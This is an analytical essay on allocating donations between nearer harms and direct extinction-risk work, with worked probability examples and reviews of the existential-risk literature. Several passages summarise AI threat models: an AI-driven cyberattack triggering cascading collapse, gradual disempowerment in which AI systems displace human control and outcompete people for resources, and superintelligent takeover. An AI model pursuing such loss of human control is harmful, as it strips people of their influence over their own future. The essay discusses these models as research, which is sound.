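Suppose there is a 10% chance of a severe crisis this century, and humanity can go extinct only in that crisis. If political and scientific institutions are intact when the crisis comes, humanity has a 95% chance of surviving it. If near-term harms have weakened those institutions, the chance is 94%.

| Institutions | Chance of a crisis | Chance that a crisis ends in extinction | Risk of extinction |
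|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Eroded | 10% | 6% | 0.6% |

Now suppose that N lowers the chance of erosion by one in a million. The risk of extinction falls by

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹,

which is L's effect exactly. It makes no difference how likely erosion was in the first place.

Of these three factors, only the donor's contribution is tiny. Neither a 10% chance of a crisis nor a 1% chance that good institutions decide how it ends is remote. If enough donors gave, they could make erosion much less likely, so this is the harmless kind of small probability, which pooling donations can raise.

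The result is only as good as the three factors, and modest changes to the story can move it a long way.

| Change to the example | Fall in risk from N | N's total |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10⁻⁹ | 101,000 |
| The crisis has only a 1% chance | 10⁻¹⁰ | 11,000 |
| N's effect on institutions lasts one decade | 10⁻¹⁰ | 11,000 |
| Erosion also raises the chance of a crisis to 11% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 161,000 |
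| Erosion can also ruin the future without a crisis | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 151,000 |

The third row assumes that the crisis is equally likely to come in any decade of the century. If N improves institutions for only ten years, it helps only if the crisis comes in those years, which has a 1% chance. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán uses "persistence" for how long such an effect lasts, and contrasts a law that the next government repeals after five years with a space shield that deflects asteroids for thousands of years. L's figure needs the same check, because research on pathogens also goes out of date.

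In the fourth row, erosion makes the crisis both more likely and harder to survive, so the risk with eroded institutions is 0.11 × 0.06, or 0.66%.

The example assumed that humanity can lose its future only through the crisis, but a society could also slide into a permanent, worthless condition without one. The last row adds this possibility, and we assume that erosion raises its probability by 0.05 percentage points. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* includes gradual, permanent loss of control among such routes, and warns that we can omit their term from the sum only if we explicitly assume that their probability is zero. The sum doesn't require any of the probabilities to be independent.

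N could also make erosion more likely. Muñoz Morán's model allows for actions that raise the risk, such as one that makes nuclear war more likely by contributing to political instability. If N raised the probability of erosion by one in a million, it would be worth 1,000 − 100,000 = −99,000 lives. The donor may not know whether N raises or lowers that probability, which is a serious objection to relying on figures like these at all.

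### Separate risks are complements

A government or a large foundation can fund both N and L. It then faces a further kind of dependence, because the value of spending on one may depend on how much it spends on the other. Two projects are complements if more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable.

Efforts against separate extinction risks are complements, because humanity has to survive all of them. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example in which humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the first chance to 9% is better than raising the second to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

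If a budget can raise either of two chances by the same amount, it is best to spend on the lower one until the two are equal, then split the rest between them. Suppose humanity has a 30% chance of surviving risk A and a 50% chance of surviving risk B, and the whole budget can add 40 percentage points to either.

| Share of budget for A | Survive A | Survive B | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 90% | 27% |
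| 50% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 75% | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| 100% | 70% | 50% | 35% |

If money does more good against one risk than another, the budget should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio of survival probability to responsiveness. People don't find this intuitive. When 783 participants in an experiment by Elga and colleagues divided $100 million among three risks, on average they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks humanity was least likely to survive.

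The effect is large here because the chances of survival are very low. If humanity instead had a 98% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving the other, eliminating the second would make work on the first only about 1% more valuable. Anyone who thinks extinction is fairly unlikely can therefore roughly add up the reductions in each risk and fund whatever gives the largest reduction per dollar.

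### Research and institutions

Complementarity may be much stronger between research and the institutions that have to use it. Vaccinating people against a disease, for example, depends both on researchers developing a vaccine and on a government being able to distribute it.

The forum post *when causes multiply* models such cases with the Cobb–Douglas function, which economists use to describe how labour and capital produce goods. Suppose that the reduction in extinction risk is proportional to

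*x*⁰·⁸ × *y*⁰·²,

where *x* is spending on research and *y* is spending on institutions. A 1% increase in *x* then gives roughly 0.8% more risk reduction, and a 1% increase in *y* gives roughly 0.2% more. At the best division of a fixed budget, the last dollar achieves the same in both places, which requires 0.8/*x* = 0.2/*y*. So *x* is four times *y*, and institutions get 20% of the money.

| Share for institutions | Risk reduction, compared with the best division |
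|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 65% |
| 5% | 87% |
| 20% | 100% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 0% |

A planner who neglects one side entirely gets nothing, but one whose division is fairly far from the best still does well. The zero results come from the choice of function, and they are hard to believe in the real world, where some institutions already exist.

The 20% applies to total spending, not to one donor's budget, because *x* and *y* in the formula are what everyone spends. If the world spends $10 billion on research and $1 billion on institutions, an extra dollar does 2.5 times as much good when spent on institutions, so a donor should give them everything. If the two figures were swapped, an extra dollar would do 40 times as much good when spent on research. The post acknowledges that donors too small to shift the global proportions should usually pick a single cause, just as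 they would if the causes simply added up.

A commenter on the post thinks even enormous successes would barely change the comparison between causes. For example, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe from 10% to 9% would raise the benefits of saving lives with bednets by about 1% at most, because civilisation would be slightly more likely to survive to enjoy them. The commenter expects diminishing returns to matter much more.

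Diminishing returns can also justify dividing a budget between options that are not complements, so a divided budget does not show that the options are complements. *concave and convex altruism* points out that a funder with two equally good causes and diminishing returns in each does better by splitting the money between them. If each cause achieves the square root of what it receives, giving $100 to one achieves 10, and giving $50 to each achieves about 14.1. Neither cause helps the other, and the funder splits the money only because the first $50 given to a cause achieves more than the second. To show that institutions and research are complements, we would need some reason to think that stronger institutions make research more useful.

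### Layers of defence are substitutes

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence that a single threat has to get through. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience means that enough people survive a global catastrophe to recover from it. The probability of extinction from that threat is

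*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*,

where *c* is the chance that prevention fails, *g* is the chance that response fails if prevention has, and *e* is the chance that resilience fails if both have.

Suppose that *c* is 20%, *g* is 50% and *e* is 10%, so *p* is 1%. Building shelters would lower *e* from 10% to 9%, which would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If better epidemic control had already lowered *g* from 50% to 25%, the same shelters would cut the risk by only 0.05 points. Better epidemic control makes shelters less valuable because humanity is less likely to need them.

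This is consistent with the claim that efforts against separate risks are complements, although both calculations multiply probabilities. Humanity must survive every risk, but only one layer has to hold against any given risk, so improving one layer reduces the benefit of improving the others.

The comparison changes if we consider relative reductions. Halving *c*, *g* or *e* halves *p*, whatever the other two are. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which of the three we can halve the most times with a given budget. For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 100% and very hard to lower, because an impact of that size is global from the start, so it makes more sense to pay for detecting asteroids and storing food. If spending on all three layers can do some good, a large enough budget should be split among them, because returns diminish in each.

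They leave aside the possibility that work on one layer directly helps or harms another. In their example, travel restrictions might slow a pandemic but also slow research into a treatment.

Unlike shelters, institutions may support all three layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "risk factor" for a condition that weakens the defences without itself threatening extinction, such as a regional war that makes countries less willing to cooperate. If a risk factor makes each layer 10% more likely to fail, *p* becomes 0.22 × 0.55 × 0.11, or about 1.33%, so the risk of extinction rises by about a third.

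This makes it easier for N to match L. With the starting risk at 1%, a project that strengthens one layer must reduce that layer's chance of failure by one part in ten million to match L. A project that strengthens all three layers needs to reduce each layer's chance of failure by only about one part in thirty million.

### When it is safe to score projects separately

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that scoring large projects separately can give badly wrong answers. In its example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at some future date, and each will halve society's consumption. Society can avert either one by giving up 35% of its consumption both today and at that date. Considered alone, averting either catastrophe is worth giving up 40%, so under an ordinary cost-benefit test society should avert both.

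| Catastrophes averted | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

In this example, society does best to avert only one catastrophe. Welfare falls faster as people get poorer, so once they have paid for the first project, paying another 35% would reduce welfare by more than the second project would add. Starting with the best project and working down the list can also fail. Martin and Pindyck give a case with three catastrophes in which the first is the best to avert if society can choose only one, but the best plan overall is to avert the other two and leave the first.

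If a single policy helps against several catastrophes, they treat the related threats as one combined catastrophe. For example, a policy against nuclear terrorism might also help against biological terrorism. N's benefits across several risks would similarly need to be added together.

For small projects, Martin and Pindyck accept the ordinary test, unless there are so many that they add up to a large one. A single donor's $1 million is small. Suppose N strengthens the response layer by one part in ten million, and L works on resilience against the same 1% risk. N's effect on survival is worth 100,000 lives, while N's success reduces L's value by one ten-millionth of 100,000 lives, or a hundredth of a life. The donor can safely ignore this interaction, but not N's own effect on survival, which is ten million times as large.

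### Which future humanity survives to have

The calculation so far has used the same figure, 10¹⁴ lives, for every way of avoiding extinction. Trammell points out in *Which World Gets Saved* that the value of the future may depend on which danger humanity has just escaped.

His example concerns human psychology. People may become steadily more peaceful, or they may always start a major war every so often. If they keep starting wars, extinction through war is more likely, but the future is also worse. So efforts to prevent war will mostly save the worse futures, while efforts to deflect asteroids will save both kinds equally.

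The table below illustrates this with invented numbers, in units equal to one good life. Both programmes lower the overall risk of extinction by 10⁻⁹.

| | Peaceful (60%) | Violent (40%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the future | 2 × 10¹⁴ | −5 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ |
| Risk removed by asteroid programme | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | worth 100,000 |
| Risk removed by war programme | 0 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | worth −50,000 |

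The average future is as valuable as before, and the asteroid programme is worth what L was worth. The war programme does harm, because the only futures it preserves are worse than extinction. Trammell notes that even if the violent future were merely less good, rather than worse than extinction, the war programme would still be worth less than the asteroid programme.

Several commenters doubt that the effect is large. A nuclear war could start by accident, which would reveal little about how violent people are. Even a deliberate war might reflect one leader or one situation, and people's behaviour could change greatly over the next million years. Another commenter expects the long-run value of the future to depend on much more general considerations, such as the fact that people usually try to make themselves happier. These are good reasons to think the two rows for the programmes should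 be more alike, but they don't show that the rows should be identical.

The same reasoning can favour indirect approaches. Trammell suggests that efforts to widen people's moral concern would lower extinction risk only by first making people better, so these efforts would mostly save good worlds. A programme that prevents extinction by keeping institutions healthy might have a similar advantage over a shelter, which works equally well for survivors of a good or bad society.

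Nearer harms could also change the value of the future without affecting survival. In Muñoz Morán's model, the expected value of the world is

Σ (probability of surviving to period *t*) × (value of period *t*),

and an action can change either factor, though he analyses only the first. Let the value of a future with eroded institutions be 10¹⁴, and suppose that keeping them intact makes it 1% better. N still lowers the chance of erosion by one in a million. Its effect on survival is worth 100,000 lives, as before, but the improvement in the future is worth almost a million.

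That figure assumes that the 1% difference lasts as long as humanity does. If 10¹⁴ lives means ten billion per century for a million years, and the difference fades after ten centuries, the improvement is worth only about 1,000 lives, the same as N's direct benefit. Extinction is permanent, so this discount doesn't apply to L. A donor who wants to credit N with improving the long future has to explain why the improvement would last.

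## How nearer harms could raise long-term risk

A donor who credits N with helping humanity survive relies on two causal links. First, the nearer harm must damage something people need in later crises, such as a competent government or trust between countries. Second, that damage must make an existential catastrophe more likely. The crisis example used invented numbers for both links. Several researchers have proposed real mechanisms, and they generally have better evidence for the first link than for the second.

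### Risk factors

*The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk, also uses the term "risk factor" for any condition that indirectly raises the probability of an existential catastrophe. A condition that lowers the probability, as better education might, is a security factor. Ord took the idea from public health, where researchers can divide ill health among diseases such as cancer and heart disease, but can also ask how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked. Smoking does its damage through those diseases, so it isn't counted as a separate one.

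Let *R* be the total probability of an existential catastrophe this century. A factor's contribution is

*R*(factor at its present level) − *R*(factor at its lowest level).

Comparing *R* at the factor's highest level with *R* at its present level shows how much worse the factor could make things.

In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview that covers this method, Ord's main example is war between great powers. He guesses that if everyone could be sure of avoiding such a war this century, total risk would fall by about a tenth, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. A tenth of his one-in-six estimate of total risk is one in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. He puts the combined risk from natural causes, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, at roughly one in 10,000. Yet he thinks people who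 worry about extinction tend to see someone working on asteroids as an ally, and someone trying to ease tensions between China and the United States as working on something else.

The first link is fairly secure here, because states built nuclear and biological weapons during the Second World War and the Cold War largely out of fear of one another. The figure of a tenth is only Ord's judgement. He has since written that, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the situation is markedly worse than anyone anticipated when he was writing the book.

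A factor that contributes a lot to long-term risk isn't necessarily a good thing to fund. At Todd's estimate of $100 billion per percentage point, a programme that removed the whole threat of great-power war for about $167 billion would be as cost-effective as direct work on extinction, but no such programme is available at any price.

Contributions can also add up to more than the total risk. Suppose an engineered disease could end humanity only if a great-power war had broken out and the treaty against biological weapons had collapsed. Preventing either would eliminate the risk, so each factor's contribution equals the whole risk.

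Ord is sceptical of stories in which two disasters strike together, because the chance of both is very small unless they are closely linked. Climate change is his main example. Suppose there is a one-in-20 chance of extreme warming, which would make extinction from a natural pandemic ten times as likely. He puts that pandemic risk at one in 10,000, so the possibility of extreme warming adds

0.05 × 9 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.000045,

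which is less than one in 20,000.

The result is very different if ordinary warming strains governments enough to affect the largest risks. Ord puts the risk from AI at 10% and the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30. If the strain makes each risk a tenth higher than it would otherwise be, it accounts for about 0.9 percentage points of the AI risk and 0.3 of the pandemic risk. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was only sketching combinations of numbers. His overall guess is that climate change contributes between 0.1 and 1 percentage points as a risk factor. He says researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk consider it a much bigger danger, largely because of indirect effects like these.

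The same arithmetic applies to N. A donor might hope that better health services in poor countries would help to stop a natural pandemic. To match L in that way, N would have to remove one part in 100,000 of the natural pandemic risk. If the same services also worked against engineered diseases, removing one part in 33 million of the risk from those diseases would be enough. An indirect benefit is worth most when it reduces the largest risks, even if its connection to a smaller risk seems more natural.

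Ord worries that people could use his idea to justify almost any project that is good for society, because a project would no longer have to target an existential risk directly. They may persuade themselves that the work they already enjoyed is also saving the world. Education, for example, may well be a security factor, but governments already spend heavily on it, so one more donor might change very little.

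### Collapse without a decisive event

Ord describes an existential catastrophe as the decisive moment of human history. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the corresponding view of AI the decisive hypothesis. On this view, the danger is a sudden event, typically one in which nobody can stop a system far more intelligent than people from pursuing a harmful goal. Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, on which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

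She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into homes through connected appliances, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. No single one of these problems threatens humanity. Then the following happens:

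1. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents.
2. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable.
3. Protests and riots spread, and people who have spent years absorbing disinformation don't trust anyone who tries to restore order.
4. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail as conditions move outside their normal range.
5. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse for good.

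This resembles the earlier example in which eroded institutions made a crisis more likely and harder to survive. Kasirzadeh adds that the harms reinforce one another. For instance, surveillance provokes resistance, and governments respond with more surveillance.

Some evidence supports parts of the first link. Kasirzadeh cites a 2024 study by Murray and colleagues that associates AI surveillance with self-censorship in several societies. It is also plausible that a government would be slower to discover its mistakes if people were afraid to criticise it, but a study of self-censorship doesn't test that.

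The link from weakened society to permanent collapse is harder to defend. Many civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity has survived every time. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19 as a local health crisis that quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but much weaker evidence that the world couldn't recover, since economies and supply chains did resume. Connections can also help with recovery, because a region that still has power can send equipment to one that doesn't.

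Kasirzadeh doesn't assign the scenario a probability. She says researchers still need to test models of these feedback loops against history and experiments, and to find warning signs that a society is approaching a breaking point.

If there is such a breaking point, preventing one harm will usually not affect whether society survives. Suppose 500 disruptions are coming, and the one that would break society is equally likely to be any from the first to the thousandth. Preventing one disruption saves society only if the 500th would have been fatal, which has a probability of one in 1,000. N is then a long shot again, though many donors together could prevent enough disruptions to make success likely.

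### States that no longer need their citizens

A society could also lose its future without collapsing. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need human work to function. Voting and consumer choice also give people some deliberate control. Kulveit and colleagues think the dependence on human work may matter more, though it is easy to overlook because no society has been without it.

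A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to educate its workers and keep them healthy. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials, who can use their judgement when a law would produce an absurd result. If AI systems did most of this work and generated most of the tax revenue, the government would lose those reasons to care what its citizens want. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to recommend, write and carry out laws.

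People could gradually lose influence over what happens to them without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose to a faster competitor relying on AI, and a country that does so may fall behind its rivals. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if everyone lives comfortably.

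Kulveit and colleagues' best historical evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Citizens of these states tend to take less part in politics, and rulers can use the money to keep the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education, and democracy followed about two generations later. These cases support the claim that governments respond to the people they depend on. But they don't show how far a government would disregard its citizens if it needed none of them, because even the richest oil state employs human soldiers.

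Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could reduce workers' share of national income, which they note has been around 60% in the United States for more than a century. That share survived the assembly line and the computer, but they argue that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do more complex ones, whereas AI may eventually do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply. If they are right, the share's past stability is little evidence that it will last. They suggest tracking the share of income that goes to AI and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, so that people could see the change happening.

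One objection is that people would notice and use one institution to restrain another. For example, voters could demand that the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this makes citizens dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. The payments would also relieve poverty, which is a nearer harm. So a programme can do a great deal of good now and still raise the risk of a permanent loss of control.

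This route also complicates the idea that N protects the future by strengthening institutions. The danger in the crisis example was a government too weak to cope, but here the government may collect more tax, suffer less corruption and run better public services than any before it. A donor who improves the state's capacity without also preserving its need to answer to citizens could help it cope with a crisis but add to the danger described here.

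### Vulnerability and response

Most research on existential risk begins with a list of hazards, such as asteroids and engineered diseases. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that such a list leaves out much of what determines whether people survive. Specialists in disasters and climate change also consider exposure (who or what is in the way), vulnerability (how easily it is harmed) and response (what people do about the hazard, which can make matters worse).

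Even a smaller volcanic eruption, for example, can cause a catastrophe if it disrupts infrastructure that the rest of the world relies on. Cremer and Kemp's other example is spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. If a war or other disaster stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming it had prevented would happen very quickly. A list of hazards would include the war and perhaps the spraying, but it could easily leave out the combination.

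They criticise Ord for separating direct risks from risk factors and prioritising the direct risks. In their view, nobody understands society well enough to separate the two. They think researchers should ask how much climate change raises the overall likelihood of extinction, given the current state of the world, rather than whether it is an existential risk.

That is very close to Ord's own question. He compares the world with and without a factor, which lets him put great-power war and asteroids on the same scale without deciding which is direct. The remaining disagreement is about numbers. Ord is willing to guess that removing one factor would lower total risk by a tenth, while Cremer and Kemp distrust such estimates and doubt that anyone can check them. They admit that their own approach is harder to carry out.

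Their point about responses applies to L as well as to N. Governments often use a threat to justify emergency powers and then keep them. Fear of a sudden nuclear attack led the United States to let the president alone order a launch and to make its military much more secretive. Cremer and Kemp think these changes made the country less democratic without clearly making it safer. A campaign against extinction could have the same effect if it persuaded governments that the danger was great enough to justify suspending normal politics. L's one-in-a-billion reduction would have to be net of any such damage.

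### What researchers have measured

Cremer and Kemp cite one statistical study of natural disasters, which found more deaths where the executive used more emergency provisions, after controlling for the disaster's size and severity. This is evidence that a government's response can affect how many people die. But leaders may also take more powers when they can see that a disaster will be especially bad, in ways that measures of severity don't capture. In that case, the expected deaths would partly explain the emergency powers, instead of the reverse. Cremer and Kemp also give only the direction of the relationship, not its size, so a donor couldn't use it to estimate how many lives a better response would save.

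Nearer harms could also raise long-term risk by reducing trust in government. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* starts with social media algorithms, which promote whatever keeps users' attention and so favour anger and false claims. In this account, voters become more divided, politicians refuse to compromise, and legislatures fail to pass laws against serious dangers. People who no longer trust the authorities may also ignore quarantines and refuse vaccines. The paper cites the misinformation that spread during COVID-19, which shows that false claims can reach many people in a pandemic but not how many died because of them.

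Researchers could compare countries with more and less trust, but they would need to measure trust before the pandemic, because a government that handles an outbreak well will earn trust. They would also have to allow for differences in wealth, age and population density. Even a convincing result would not show that trust affects the risk of extinction. Suppose a disease infects half the world and kills 1% of those infected, and that greater trust would have kept infections to 40%. Trust would then have saved eight million lives, but humanity would have survived either way. If the disease killed everyone it infected, greater trust would raise the number of survivors from four billion to 4.8 billion, and humanity would still survive in both cases. Trust would affect the risk of extinction only if it made the difference to whether the last few communities escaped, and researchers can't learn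 whether it would from ordinary pandemics.

Some historical evidence bears on the second link, and most of it is reassuring. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and diseases from Europe may have killed as much as 90% of the population of the Americas, but neither came close to causing human extinction. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord notes that *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion, so the natural risk must have been much lower.

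For nearly all of that time, people had no states, hospitals or treaties. Humanity therefore didn't need strong institutions to survive natural hazards, and it is hard to see how weakening them now would make those hazards a serious threat to the species. Institutions could matter far more for dangers that people create, because governments decide whether to build and use weapons. But nuclear weapons have existed for less than a century, and engineered pandemics on the scale that Ord fears have never happened.

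None of these works measures the whole chain from a nearer harm to human extinction. A donor can find data on whether a programme improves a health service, and perhaps on whether better health services save lives in an epidemic. But she has to rely on scenarios like Kasirzadeh's and guesses like Ord's to estimate the chance that better health services would decide whether humanity survives.

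## Objections to the argument from dependence

Suppose a donor finds one of these mechanisms convincing, even though nobody has measured the whole chain. She might then argue as follows:

1. Some nearer harms erode capacities such as competent government and trust between countries.
2. Humanity will need those capacities to avert a later existential catastrophe.
3. So reducing nearer harms deserves priority, even for someone who cares mainly about the long future.

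The conclusion doesn't yet follow from the two premises, which imply only that reducing some nearer harms lowers long-term risk by some amount. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, N is the better option only if it lowers that risk at least 99% as much as L does.

The donor must therefore also assume that reducing nearer harms lowers long-term risk about as much per dollar as the best direct work does. Most of the objections are reasons to doubt this assumption.

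### Suspicious convergence

The donor might have supported bednets for years because they save lives cheaply. If she then became convinced that the long future matters most, she might look at her options again and conclude that bednets are also the best way to protect it. Some people who compare charities would call this a suspicious convergence. The best programme for one purpose is unlikely to also be the best for a very different one, so she may have been looking for reasons to keep doing what she already did.

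Suppose someone scores 1,000 programmes by how much they help people now, and then by how much they help humanity survive. If the scores are unrelated, the top programme on the first list has a one-in-1,000 chance of being top of the second. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, we should expect the best programme for people now to score better on survival than about 95% of the others, which still leaves about 50 programmes ahead of it.

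It would be surprising if the same programme were best both for saving lives now and for reducing long-term risks, partly because programmes specialise. A bednet charity that wants to save as many lives as possible will work where malaria is worst, not where a government's collapse would be most dangerous for the rest of the world. Such an overlap is less surprising if there are only a few options, the two purposes are closely related, or one programme is far ahead of all the others.

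Suspecting the donor of bias doesn't show that she is wrong. She can also retreat to the weaker claim that some programmes helping people now are very good for the long future too. But that would give her a reason to choose different programmes. The table compares three ways to spend the same budget, using invented figures and 10¹⁴ future lives.

| Programme | Lives saved now | Fall in extinction risk | Expected total |
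|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 1,000 | 10⁻¹² | 1,100 |
| Detecting epidemics in poor countries | 200 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 80,200 |
| L | 0 | 10⁻⁹ | 100,000 |

If these figures were right, the argument from dependence would strongly favour epidemic detection over bednets, although bednets save five times as many people now. It would give almost no support to a programme that treats painful but harmless skin conditions, however much good the treatment does. A donor who accepts the argument but still funds exactly what she did before should recheck her reasoning.

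She might reply that direct work on extinction is too speculative. That may be true, but the link from bednets to human survival is speculative too, so she needs a reason to think bednets are the safer guess.

### Targeted and broad work

Targeted work addresses a particular danger, as research on new pathogens does, while broad work improves something that helps with many dangers, such as the quality of government. One objection to the argument from dependence is that targeted work usually lowers the risk more than broad work for the same money, because fewer people already fund it. Broad work can have a much larger possible benefit and still be a worse use of the next dollar, as we saw with great-power war and education.

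Defenders of broad work can reply that people can target only the dangers they have recognised. A donor in 1900 could not have funded nuclear arms control, but she could have supported diplomacy and scientific education. Suppose the total risk of extinction is 10%, with four percentage points from known threats and six from unidentified ones. A broad programme that removes one part in 100 million of the whole risk lowers it by 10⁻⁹, as much as L does. If it helped only against the known threats, it would lower the risk by 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. But it's hard to be confident that a programme will work against an unknown threat, and a more capable government might create one.

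Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, discuss a related case for broad work, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, AI endangers humanity only in combination with ordinary failings, such as recklessness, poor foresight and regulators who serve special interests. Since we already have good reasons to reduce those failings, we would have little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligent system takes over.

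Swoboda and colleagues agree that reducing these failings would prevent many serious harms, but they don't think doing so makes more specific research unnecessary. Someone may have to study the takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter most. If defenders of the argument count every possible mistake as human frailty, their advice becomes too general to be useful. People may also be unable to overcome their failings sufficiently, and if a superintelligent system is dangerous, they may get only one chance. The same replies apply to the argument from dependence. Even if better institutions are necessary for survival, they may not be sufficient, and a donor still has to know which parts of them to improve.

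### Cluelessness

A donor who counts N's indirect effects also has to know whether they are good or bad. In a 2020 talk, Greaves divided the effects that a simple cost-effectiveness calculation leaves out into two kinds. Knock-on effects follow from the intended result. For example, a child who survives malaria may grow up and have children. Side effects arise in other ways. For example, if foreign charities run the clinics, local people might put less pressure on their government to provide a health service, which would weaken one of the institutions that N was supposed to protect.

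Greaves's main example is population. Saving a child may make later generations larger, because the child may become a parent, or smaller, because parents tend to have fewer children when fewer children die. Even if the donor knew which effect was larger, she wouldn't know whether a larger population makes humanity safer, since it could affect economic growth, conflict and existential risk. Greaves expects these effects to matter more overall than the roughly 60 years of life the donor gives one child, but says she doesn't know whether they are good or bad.

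More detailed calculations help a little. In 2012, the charity evaluator GiveWell assessed the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, mainly by the deaths it prevented among children under five. By 2020, GiveWell also included non-fatal illness, stillbirths, treatment costs and mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide. Greaves praises these additions but points out that the calculation still omits almost everything that happens in later generations.

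Some unpredictable effects pose no problem for decision-making. If someone helps an old woman across the road, the slight delay to traffic may change which people meet and which children they have. But we have no more reason to think that helping will lead to the birth of a tyrant than to think that not helping will, so the two possibilities cancel out in expectation. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. Cluelessness is complex when we have real reasons on both sides and can't tell how to weigh them, as with population. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that this distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

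*Maximal Cluelessness* (2020) considers what follows from combining cluelessness with the maximality rule, a permissive decision principle. Under this rule, a donor who can't settle on one set of probabilities may choose any option unless some alternative is better on every set she considers reasonable. The table gives invented limits for N and L.

| | Most favourable view | Least favourable view |
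|---|---|---|
| N's effect on extinction risk | lowers it by 10⁻¹⁰ | raises it by 10⁻¹⁰ |
| N's expected total | 11,000 lives | −9,000 lives |
| L's effect on extinction risk | lowers it by 2 × 10⁻⁹ | raises it by 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| L's expected total | 200,000 lives | −50,000 lives |

If she considers every combination of these views reasonable, the rule permits both N and L, because each is better than the other on some combination. It also permits her to keep the money. *Maximal Cluelessness* concludes that many of the rankings used to compare causes are in tension with apparently reasonable assumptions about choice under uncertainty.

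Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, thinks donors can do more to answer this worry when it concerns nearer work. A bednet might save a child who, after many coincidences, becomes a brutal military leader. Friederich treats such cases as simple cluelessness, because the result depends on countless unpredictable details. Effects that occur more regularly, however, leave evidence. GiveWell, for example, looked at whether the Against Malaria Foundation's work makes mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, damages local markets for nets, leads to unequal treatment within communities or draws skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none of these effects was likely to outweigh the benefits. Friederich also considers the fear that saving lives will cause overpopulation and ecological collapse. He replies that life expectancy and child mortality have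 improved greatly since mid-twentieth-century writers predicted disaster, and that catastrophes on the predicted scale haven't happened.

GiveWell's checks are reassuring for someone who funds bednets to help people now, but less useful to someone who funds them to prevent extinction, because they provide very little evidence about whether bednets make extinction more or less likely.

### Whether direct work escapes cluelessness

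Friederich reports that Greaves's preferred response is to choose work that aims at the long future from the start, such as reducing the risk of extinction. He doubts that this avoids the problem. One of his examples is research on cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The research could lead governments to consider the idea, plan for it and eventually lower temperatures. But governments might also try less hard to cut emissions once they think they have an alternative, and the particles would change rainfall as well as temperature. Researchers can't easily find out which effect would be larger, because even a small trial of the spraying could weaken the effort to cut emissions, whereas donors to a bednet charity can study its past record.

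He gives several other ways in which direct work could backfire:

- Reducing nuclear stockpiles could weaken a country's ability to retaliate, which would make a first strike more tempting.
- Scientists who make pathogens more dangerous in order to prepare for pandemics could cause an outbreak or help someone build a weapon.
- A company that tries to develop advanced AI before less careful competitors could cause it to arrive before anyone knows how to make it safe.
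- Publicising a neglected danger could give people who want to cause harm an idea they hadn't considered.

Friederich therefore thinks that complex cluelessness is probably the rule in work on existential risk.

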